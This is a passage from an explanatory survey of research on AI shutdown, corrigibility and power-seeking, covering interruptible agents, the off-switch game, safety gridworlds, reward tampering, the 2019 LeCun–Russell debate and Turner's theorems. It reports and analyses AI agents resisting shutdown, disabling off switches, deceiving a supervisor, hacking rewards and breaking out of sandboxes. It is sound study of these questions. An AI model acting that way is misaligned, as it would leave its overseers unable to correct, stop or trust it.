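If someone forces the agent to stop, Sarsa uses the forced action as a′, the next action in its update, and that action's low value reduces the estimated values of the actions that led to it. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so the forced action doesn't affect its estimates. In an example from the paper, the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, a return of 1.8. It can also move to a state with a reward of 1 per step, a return of 2 without interruptions, but an interruption there forces an action with no reward. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the return from moving is at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning moves. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by drawing a′ from the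 agent's own policy instead of using the action actually taken.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* also proved that an ideal agent, which no real computer could run, could be safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. The paper presented this as a counterexample to the concern, which it attributed to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. MIRI, in *New paper: Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), called the work a new approach to corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

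The counterexample shows that great intelligence does not by itself make an agent resist being stopped, but this agent is safe because it plans on the false assumption that nobody will ever stop it again. The proofs also require enough exploration, so the button must sometimes fail at first and becomes 100% reliable only in the limit, which is a drawback for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same approach could make policy-search methods safe. These methods include the policy-gradient algorithms that companies now use to train language models.

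In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested evolution strategies, which treat the agent as a black box and keep whatever changes raise its total reward. The agent first chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In simulation, it earned 0 points for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, it earned 2 for doing the task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before each real attempt, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the run, with a 3-point penalty, if the simulated agent exploited the flaw.

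Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor kept catching them. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in simulation but exploited the flaw outside it. Langlois and Everitt compared this to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it no longer has to. They concluded that many RL algorithms do not maximise reward when something alters the agent's actions, and that designers can use this to keep agents controllable. Their results also support Omohundro in one respect, because the algorithm that maximised reward most faithfully produced the policies that deceived the supervisor.

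### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong tried to make the agent indifferent to interruption. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two other approaches: making the agent act as if shutdown will never happen, and making it uncertain about its own reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell developed the uncertainty approach at Berkeley in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

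Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 | 2.4 |

Waiting is better than acting by 2.0, the expected loss that the human prevents (0.4 × 5). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational and informed, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. An ordinary RL agent has no incentive to wait, because it takes its reward function as given. It treats a person at the switch as a random event that sometimes stops it from earning reward.

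The robot has less reason to wait for the human's decision when the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4e, which exceeds the 0.4 from acting until e reaches about 0.45. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +4, acting is worth 3.55 and waiting 3.8 − 4.05e, so the robot does better to act without consulting a human who errs more than about 6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when human rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only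 if it is uncertain.

Designers can't just add more uncertainty, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Interrupting the human must also reduce utility only slightly, if at all. In the first example, the robot should ask as long as the interruption reduces utility by less than 2.0, but the confident robot should ask only if the reduction is less than 0.25.

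Errors in the robot's design may do more damage. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built cases in which a mistake in the programmed reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. Carey preferred to make obedience depend on one small, verified module rather than on a correct model of everything people might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that a robot with other ways to learn about the objective might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

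A robot may not let even a perfectly rational human switch it off if it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

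| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the pair does best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the switch, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a reward-uncertain agent shuts down when it should. These include that the human never asks for a shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. No designer can guarantee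 the first condition, though a very capable system might well meet the second.

### The gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned these ideas into tests that anyone could run. The team, all at DeepMind, included Orseau and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. Each test took place on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In four of them, which covered interruption, side effects, an absent supervisor and reward gaming, the reward that the agent sees differs from a hidden performance score that records what the designers want. The other four tested robustness to self-modification, changed conditions, and friendly or hostile intentions in the environment, as well as robustness during exploration.

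In a typical world the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, with at most 100 steps. In the off-switch world, a cell in a corridor freezes the agent half the time, and a frozen agent keeps losing a point per step until step 100. A button off the direct path disables the freezing. On a ten-step route, for example, walking straight through scores 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30 on average, while adding a five-step detour to press the button scores 35. An agent that maximises the visible reward will press the button.

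Two other worlds offer a smaller temptation. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the following values for them.

| World | Route | Visible reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | Push a box where it gets stuck | 45 | 35 |
| Side effects | Take longer and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |
| Supervisor absent | Cross the forbidden tile | 47 | 17 |
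| Supervisor absent | Walk around it | 41 | 41 |

Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow, two leading deep RL agents at the time. After some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they scored poorly on the hidden measures and fell short of the best return in the robustness worlds. Leike and colleagues had expected the failures on the hidden measures because neither agent had a mechanism for dealing with those measures. They acknowledged that judging an agent by a score it never receives could look unfair. The tests show that standard agents do not follow a constraint that their reward leaves out. They only weakly support instrumental convergence in general, because the designers placed the button next to the route.

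Langlois and Everitt later tested algorithms in the off-switch world and in another world from the suite, where the agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then often moves at random. Q-learning agents left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while agents trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The algorithms don't distinguish a supervisor's override from self-inflicted damage. Both change the agent's future actions, so an algorithm either takes account of both or ignores both. To get the right behaviour in each case, the designer has to decide in advance which changes the algorithm should treat as part of the environment.

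In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the suite to text and gave it to language models. They told each model which symbol it controlled and which moves it could make, but not what the task was. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, with a maximum of about 40 in each column.

| Model | Absent supervisor: visible | Absent supervisor: hidden | Off switch: visible | Off switch: hidden |
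| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The last model got its excellent off-switch score by accident. It mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, moved into it, and interpreted the end of the episode as a successful pickup. The GPT models' low scores don't show resistance to shutdown, since successful resistance would have earned them plenty of visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao then used RL to train smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on these worlds. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it, because the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found, before finding a safe one.

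### Would an advanced agent tamper with its reward?

The gridworlds put the temptation within a few steps of the agent. Whether a more general agent would go looking for one is a question that Marcus Hutter and his colleagues took up in theory. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separated the reward that the world properly generates from the reward that the agent observes. In each state s, a function d turns the first into the second:

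observed reward = d(inner reward)

When the sensor is accurate, the agent observes the true reward. But if the agent learns that it can reach a state where the sensor always shows the maximum reward of 1, maximising observed reward leads it there, whatever its designers wanted. Everitt and Hutter proposed that the agent instead treat rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function, with a constraint that rules out actions that would corrupt the evidence.

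Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to catastrophic outcomes in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagined a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

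An agent can have reason to run such a test even if it doubts the test will work. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly and loses one step's reward if the test fails. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 60 for honest work and 100 for permanent control of the camera, so testing has the higher expected return if the agent gives the camera hypothesis more than about a 1.5% chance. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. If the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to protect the camera from anyone who might undo the tampering, and to keep using resources to make its control more secure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne stated six assumptions behind this conclusion, and each is open to objection.

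| Assumption | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | Many RL agents build no explicit model of the world, let alone of their own sensors |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of experiments | Common RL methods explore by random variation, and many agents stop learning after release |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | Training might supply such a bias, though nobody knows how to guarantee it |
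| Telling the hypotheses apart costs little | Overseers could watch for such tests and make them expensive |
| With a rich enough set of actions, tampering is probably possible | Designers can restrict the actions, as they do for a chess program |
| An advanced agent would probably beat people who tried to stop it | People may have other capable systems on their side |

The objections about planning and exploration are strong for most RL agents built so far, but weaker for the general-purpose planners the argument describes. All six assumptions also presuppose that the agent is trying to maximise its reward. A policy that just kept the habits or goals that training rewarded might ignore the camera, though it could still have reasons to seek resources for whatever it pursues.

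*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models shutdown and tampering together. The agent has one action that turns it off, with a reward of 0 forever, and another that permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. The paper proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of this kind. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out tampering and interference with shutdown. The impossibility result assumes that the agent still counts the constant as reward after tampering, which Hibbard, as well as Everitt and Hutter, tried to prevent.

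### Rewarding the means

An agent that doesn't tamper with its reward can still earn it without doing what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The paper later appeared at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, and its senior author, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, is a mainstream RL researcher. RL researchers had already met the basic problem by 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a destination and it learned to ride in circles.

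Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can either stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

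Suppose the designers' reward function gives +1 in the intermediate state because people see it as progress. Going round the cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues proved that when M is large enough and ε small enough, even a slight mixing of this kind leads to the worst outcome. The danger arises when the agent can rarely visit the states that people value for their own sake but can easily remain in a state that is only useful for reaching them.

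They also showed how a common method of learning rewards from human choices produces the error. The method assumes that people compare short stretches of behaviour by the reward in each. If people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the learned reward includes the value of the future, and in the simplest version of the method it equals that value up to a constant. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent trained on learned rewards for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues caution that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings, and leave a general theorem to future work.

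Instrumental convergence concerns the means an agent adopts for its own goals, and it can apply even when its designers specified the goal perfectly. Marklund and colleagues are instead concerned with the means to people's goals, which enter the agent's reward by mistake. In one case, people want the agent to shut down, and a learned reward may reward it for each step towards doing so. The agent then has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps without ever finishing. The researchers describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, in contrast to the usual argument, though strictly the agent still stays on as a means of collecting more of the mistaken reward. The mechanism is new in explaining where a reward that favours staying on might come from, and it requires neither a superintelligent agent nor one that understands its own off switch.

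## What did the 2019 public debate settle?

In 2019, while theorists were working out when an agent would leave its off switch alone, several well-known AI researchers argued about the same question on Facebook. The debate settled only that a reward-maximising agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. It left open how often that reason would prevail and whether people would build such an agent without adequate safeguards.

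The argument began on 26 September 2019, when Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. They also argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never evolved, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun thought weapons and lost jobs deserved more worry than an accidental AI takeover.

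LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where it started a long debate in the comments. The LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the debate. Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected that the worry had never depended on evolved drives, and restated Omohundro's argument with a stock-trading AI instead of the chess robot. Stuart Russell supported the objection with an MDP about a coffee-fetching robot. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher in Montreal, asked LeCun to respond and became the unofficial moderator. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, joined later.

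The participants were arguing about an RL model, but none of them was a mainstream RL researcher. Russell and LeCun are borderline cases, and LeCun (2024) complained in slides for a Harvard lecture that RL "requires insane amounts of trials". The debate is therefore poor evidence of what the RL field thought in 2019, although people often cite it as the mainstream's answer to instrumental convergence.

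### Does the coffee robot always press the button?

In Russell's MDP, the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot would necessarily press the button, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He said nobody could dispute this because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

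It depends on numbers he left out. Suppose delivery takes two steps, and at each step the human switches the robot off with probability p. The coffee is worth 1, multiplied by the discount factor γ for every step it takes to arrive. Pressing the button takes one extra step, during which the human can still switch the robot off. After that, the robot can't be switched off.

Going straight for the coffee: (γ(1 − p))²

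Pressing the button first: γ³(1 − p)

Pressing is better only if γ is greater than 1 − p. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, going straight is worth 0.885 and pressing first is worth 0.922, so the robot presses. At the same γ and p = 0.005, going straight is worth 0.970 and pressing first is worth 0.965, so the robot leaves the human alone because the delay from pressing lowers the value more than the risk does.

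Russell's "however small" is correct if the robot does not discount, or if pressing the button adds no delay. He said only that such an MDP was trivial to construct, which is true, but the result does not hold for every coffee robot. Longer errands favour his argument, because the risk of shutdown builds up at every step while pressing the button still takes only one. If delivery takes n steps, pressing is better whenever γ exceeds (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The table uses γ = 0.99.

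| Steps to deliver | Going straight (p = 5%) | Pressing first (p = 5%) | Pressing is better when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.931 | Never |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.922 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.851 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.344 | 0.01% |

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal, since in the real world other humans might retaliate or might already have built robots to protect people. His objection is easy to add to the calculation. If pressing the button leads someone to stop the robot for good with probability q, the value of pressing is multiplied by 1 − q. With p = 0.05, a retaliation probability of about 4% is enough to deter the robot on the two-step errand, compared with about 36% on the ten-step errand.

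Zador then considered an omnipotent robot, which would have nothing to fear from retaliation. He wrote that it would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador had a good argument that killing is rarely the best way for a robot to stay on, but his alternative still left people unable to switch the robot off.

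Alexander Turner had spent that summer trying to prove his theorems about power-seeking, and he later called the debate "really, really confused". In his view, the participants should have fixed an environment, said which objectives the agent might have, and then argued about how likely power-seeking was to be optimal or to result from training. Instead they argued about whether pressing the button was optimal, as if that had one answer. The coffee robot example supports his point, since the same robot with the same goal presses the button or ignores it depending on how far away the coffee is. Turner also pointed out that processes other than evolution might produce a survival instinct. But he thought Zador and LeCun had raised one good question, which was why an objective that people choose should reward power-seeking at all.

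### Would anyone build such a robot?

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, and was annoyed that Russell had told *Vanity Fair* otherwise. He did not dispute the mathematics, but he thought instrumental convergence mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people could design a superintelligent machine yet would give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He listed five reasons not to worry.

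| LeCun's reason | Answer | How much survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself | The danger comes before delivery, and a robot with a standing job is never finished | It holds for one-off tasks |
| Only very stupid people would leave safeguards out of the objective | Russell: companies already give powerful systems the wrong objective | Safeguards work for harms that designers foresee |
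| Designers can add terms to the objective when the machine misbehaves | A machine that maximises its present objective has a reason to prevent the change | It holds while people keep control of the machine |
| Physics limits any machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack | Software can copy itself to other computers | It holds for a single robot |
| A machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power | Bengio, interpreting Russell: the defender would have weapons and might be misaligned too | LeCun asserted it without evidence |

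Rossi argued more gently for safeguards, writing that it would be odd to build a robot that can kill people without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. She agreed that aligning machines with human values was still a research problem but was more optimistic about it than Russell.

For a harm that designers can name, the calculation supports Rossi and LeCun. On the two-step errand with p = 0.05, pressing the button gains the robot only 0.037 of a coffee, so a penalty of 0.04 would stop it. This also gives a precise meaning to LeCun's remark that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. On the ten-step errand the gain grows to about 0.31, but a designer could still easily set a larger penalty. However, the penalty covers only the button. If the robot can instead spend one step locking the human out of the kitchen, it can again expect 0.922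 of a coffee. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute made this point in the thread, writing that there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective. He also wrote that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

Russell also argued that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, because what he calls the standard model of AI assumes that the designer knows the objective and fixes it in advance. LeCun gave the best example while arguing that companies correct their mistakes. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point. Facebook's platform was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its designers had given it an objective that they later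 had to abandon.

Russell and LeCun were both right about Facebook. The company did give a powerful system a bad objective, so LeCun could not say that only fools in a fantasy world would do so. It also changed the objective afterwards, and the system did nothing to prevent that. Russell's robot differs because one of its available actions stops people from interfering. In the thread's most direct criticism of RL practice, Russell recommended keeping RL with a fixed objective out of systems that deal with people, since the agent would learn to manipulate them to get more reward.

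LeCun insisted that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody founded fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they maximised profit and, by his account, outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. LeCun, by contrast, saw corporations as superhuman entities that societies have long kept in check by law, though he conceded that this sometimes fails.

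A better defence of LeCun's position, *Fetch The Coffee!*, appeared on LessWrong a month later. It argues that Russell's example mixes up two machines. One is a "Javan Roomba", a simple device with coffee-fetching built in, for which killing a human is merely "Button A". It could hurt someone, as any industrial machine could, but it poses no threat to humanity. The other is a "Promethean Servant", which can carry out requests it never trained for. It has to work out for itself that the coffee should be hot and in a cup, that a picture of coffee won't do, and that it shouldn't travel via Timbuktu. The post argues that a machine that gets all this right would probably also realise that it had failed if it killed someone while delivering the coffee.

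Commenters replied that the servant could understand all this and still not care. Its real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and it could serve coffee impeccably while planning to create beings whose requests were easier to satisfy. This reply is logically sound, but it assumes that training gives the servant a crude objective despite an excellent understanding of what people mean. Whether training does that is an empirical question that can't be settled by Russell's MDP or the servant example.

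### Could people correct it in time?

In his summary, Bengio wrote that everything depended on whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He wasn't sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not willing to take even that risk. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one, and that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

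Bengio also asked what would happen if an AI were clever enough to foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun answered that people could then build an equally powerful AI to set the objective, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and another judges them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed judge ends up repeating one kind of output. He made the same point about actor-critic RL, in which one network, the policy, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out. Because the critic is often wrong, he said, researchers use it to reduce noise in training and not as the objective. This claim is too sweeping, since some RL algorithms do train the policy to maximize the critic's estimates. But those algorithms need extra corrections because the policy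 learns to exploit the critic's mistakes, which is the problem Bengio was worried about.

LeCun's best argument was that almost no AI systems in 2019 were autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance, and afterwards they carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they couldn't devise new strategies for it. Agents that could do so existed only in games and simple simulations. Until someone had a plausible design for such an agent in the real world, he said, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that pursuing the wrong objective more effectively would be a problem, and that they could see this without knowing how a future system would pursue it.

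Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. He said that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He added that there should be an easy way to train details of the objective through interaction, much as parents teach children. He still thought there was little risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that people could not change. But in listing these agreements he assumed that people would still be able to intervene, which Russell's MDP gives reason to doubt.

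### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

Bengio has since moved much closer to Russell, and is now on Russell's side by the test he used in 2019 to tell Russell and LeCun apart. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he traced the change to ChatGPT, which made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that training by RL leads to instrumental goals and potentially to reward hacking, so that an AI has a drive to do things nobody asked for. He said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him, though he did not claim that companies' current fixes were sure to fail.

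Bengio does not blame RL alone, however. He told 80,000 Hours that language models also inherit a drive for self-preservation from the human text they learn to imitate. As evidence, he cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown, which is hard to explain as a means to the models' own goals but is very human behavior. If he is right, some of the self-preservation researchers see in language models comes from imitation, not instrumental convergence. That is still a problem for *Don't Fear the Terminator*, because a machine that never evolved a survival instinct could learn one from human text. Zador and LeCun had expected intelligence to serve the goals people set for it, but Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) that today's AIs have goals "that we did not put in".

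His remedy is "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and, like the laws of physics, favours no outcome. According to notes in *World Modeling Workshop 2026* on a talk he gave in Montreal in February 2026, he would keep the system free of goals by using a training objective that depends only on data already observed, never on the effects of its predictions. This rules out training the predictor with RL, either in the real world or in a learned model of it, because an RL agent's reward depends on the effects of its actions.

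Later that month, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. LeCun responded in a post, which the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He rejected "the whole premise" because he thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason: they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants "objective-driven" systems, built so that they can only fulfil the goals people give them and must obey safety guardrails while doing so.

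In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain that such a system would plan using a world model that predicts the result of each action. A person specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure searches for the actions that lead there. This is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than a language model is, since the machine works out the best plan for a stated goal. The important difference from the coffee robot is the guardrail. If it is an absolute constraint and not a penalty, the robot won't press the button however long the errand is, but designers still have to think of the kitchen door. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism of an earlier version of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He located the problem in the "Intrinsic Cost" module, the hard-wired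 part that determines what the machine tries to avoid.

The two men's plans are less different than their exchange suggests, because Bengio also wants to build agents eventually. He told 80,000 Hours that one could build an agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. That agent would have a goal and a guardrail too. Bengio's main concern is that a clever policy trained separately from its guardrail would find the cases the guardrail gets wrong, as people do when they jailbreak a chatbot. He had said much the same about critics and discriminators in 2019. His solution is for the predictor to give a confidence estimate with each answer, so that the system can reject the doubtful ones. This will work only if the estimates are low when the answers are likely to be wrong.

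LeCun remains unworried. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not troubled by an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may well be right, but in 2019 he had answered Russell by saying that almost no AI system was autonomous. These agents acted autonomously and broke into another company's systems while doing as they were told, which is the kind of behavior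 Russell had described with his coffee robot.

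## Does the mathematics show that optimal agents seek power?

The mathematics shows that optimal agents seek power for most ways of assigning rewards, in simplified environments with the right structure. It doesn't show that trained agents will do the same, and Alexander Turner, who led the work, no longer thinks the result has any practical bearing on AI alignment.

In 2019, Russell, LeCun and the others had argued about one robot with one goal. Turner wanted to know what an optimal agent would do across all the goals it might have. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already proved a theorem about resource-seeking, but as Tarsney points out, they assumed a world divided into regions and an agent that allocates resources among them. Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli assumed only a finite Markov decision process and did not specify the rewards.

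### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to each state. The best an agent can do from state s is the optimal value V*(s), the expected return of an optimal policy that starts there. The agent has a lot of power in s if this value is high on average over many reward functions:

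POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The capitals distinguish the formal quantity from the everyday word. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1. Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards.

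The average depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only for being switched off, the off state has the most POWER possible. A neutral starting point is to give each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

### Three rooms and an off switch

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or walk into a hall with three doors. Each door leads to a room that it can never leave, and it can't leave the off state either. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards is n/(n + 1) on average. The off state offers one future, so its POWER is 1/2, while the hall offers three, so its POWER is 3/4. Each room has a POWER of 1/2 because the agent has no choices left inside. An agent that enters the hall therefore gains POWER and gives it up one step later.

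When γ is close to 1, almost all of the return comes from the state where the agent ends up. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With heavier discounting, the reward in the hall also matters. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and falls to 50% as γ approaches 0.

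Other assumptions about the rewards change the answer much more. The table uses rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ close to 1.

| How the rewards arise | Chance that staying on is optimal |
| --- | --- |
| All four independent | 75% |
| Ten rooms instead of three, all independent | 91% |
| All three rooms always have the same reward | 50% |
| Designers add 0.25 to the reward for being off | 50% |
| Designers add 0.5 to the reward for being off | 27% |
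| Designers add 1 to the reward for being off | 0% |

Extra rooms make shutdown less attractive only if the agent values some of them more than others. If it values them all equally, three rooms are worth no more to it than one.

With a lower discount factor, even independent rewards can favour the less powerful option. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an agent that can move to a dead end or to a state with a further choice. When rewards cluster towards the top of their range, the dead end is optimal for about 91% of reward functions at one discount factor. The other route yields a weighted average of several rewards, which is less likely to be close to the maximum than a single reward is.

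### What the theorems prove

The 2021 version of the paper does not need random rewards. It starts with any reward function and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal if at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

For example, the four end states might have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which designers can arrange in 24 ways. Being off is best in 6 of them, and one of the rooms is best in the other 18. The proof takes any arrangement in which being off is best and swaps that reward with the first room's, which makes the first room best. Each arrangement in which switching off is best therefore has a partner in which staying on is best, so switching off can't be best in more than half of them.

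One such swap proves that staying on is optimal for at least half of the arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the bound to three quarters in a similar toy environment by counting swaps with all three of the other end states. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

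These swaps depend on a symmetry in the environment. The futures available after one action must contain a copy of the futures available after the other, apart from the names of the states. Given such symmetries, Turner and colleagues proved that:

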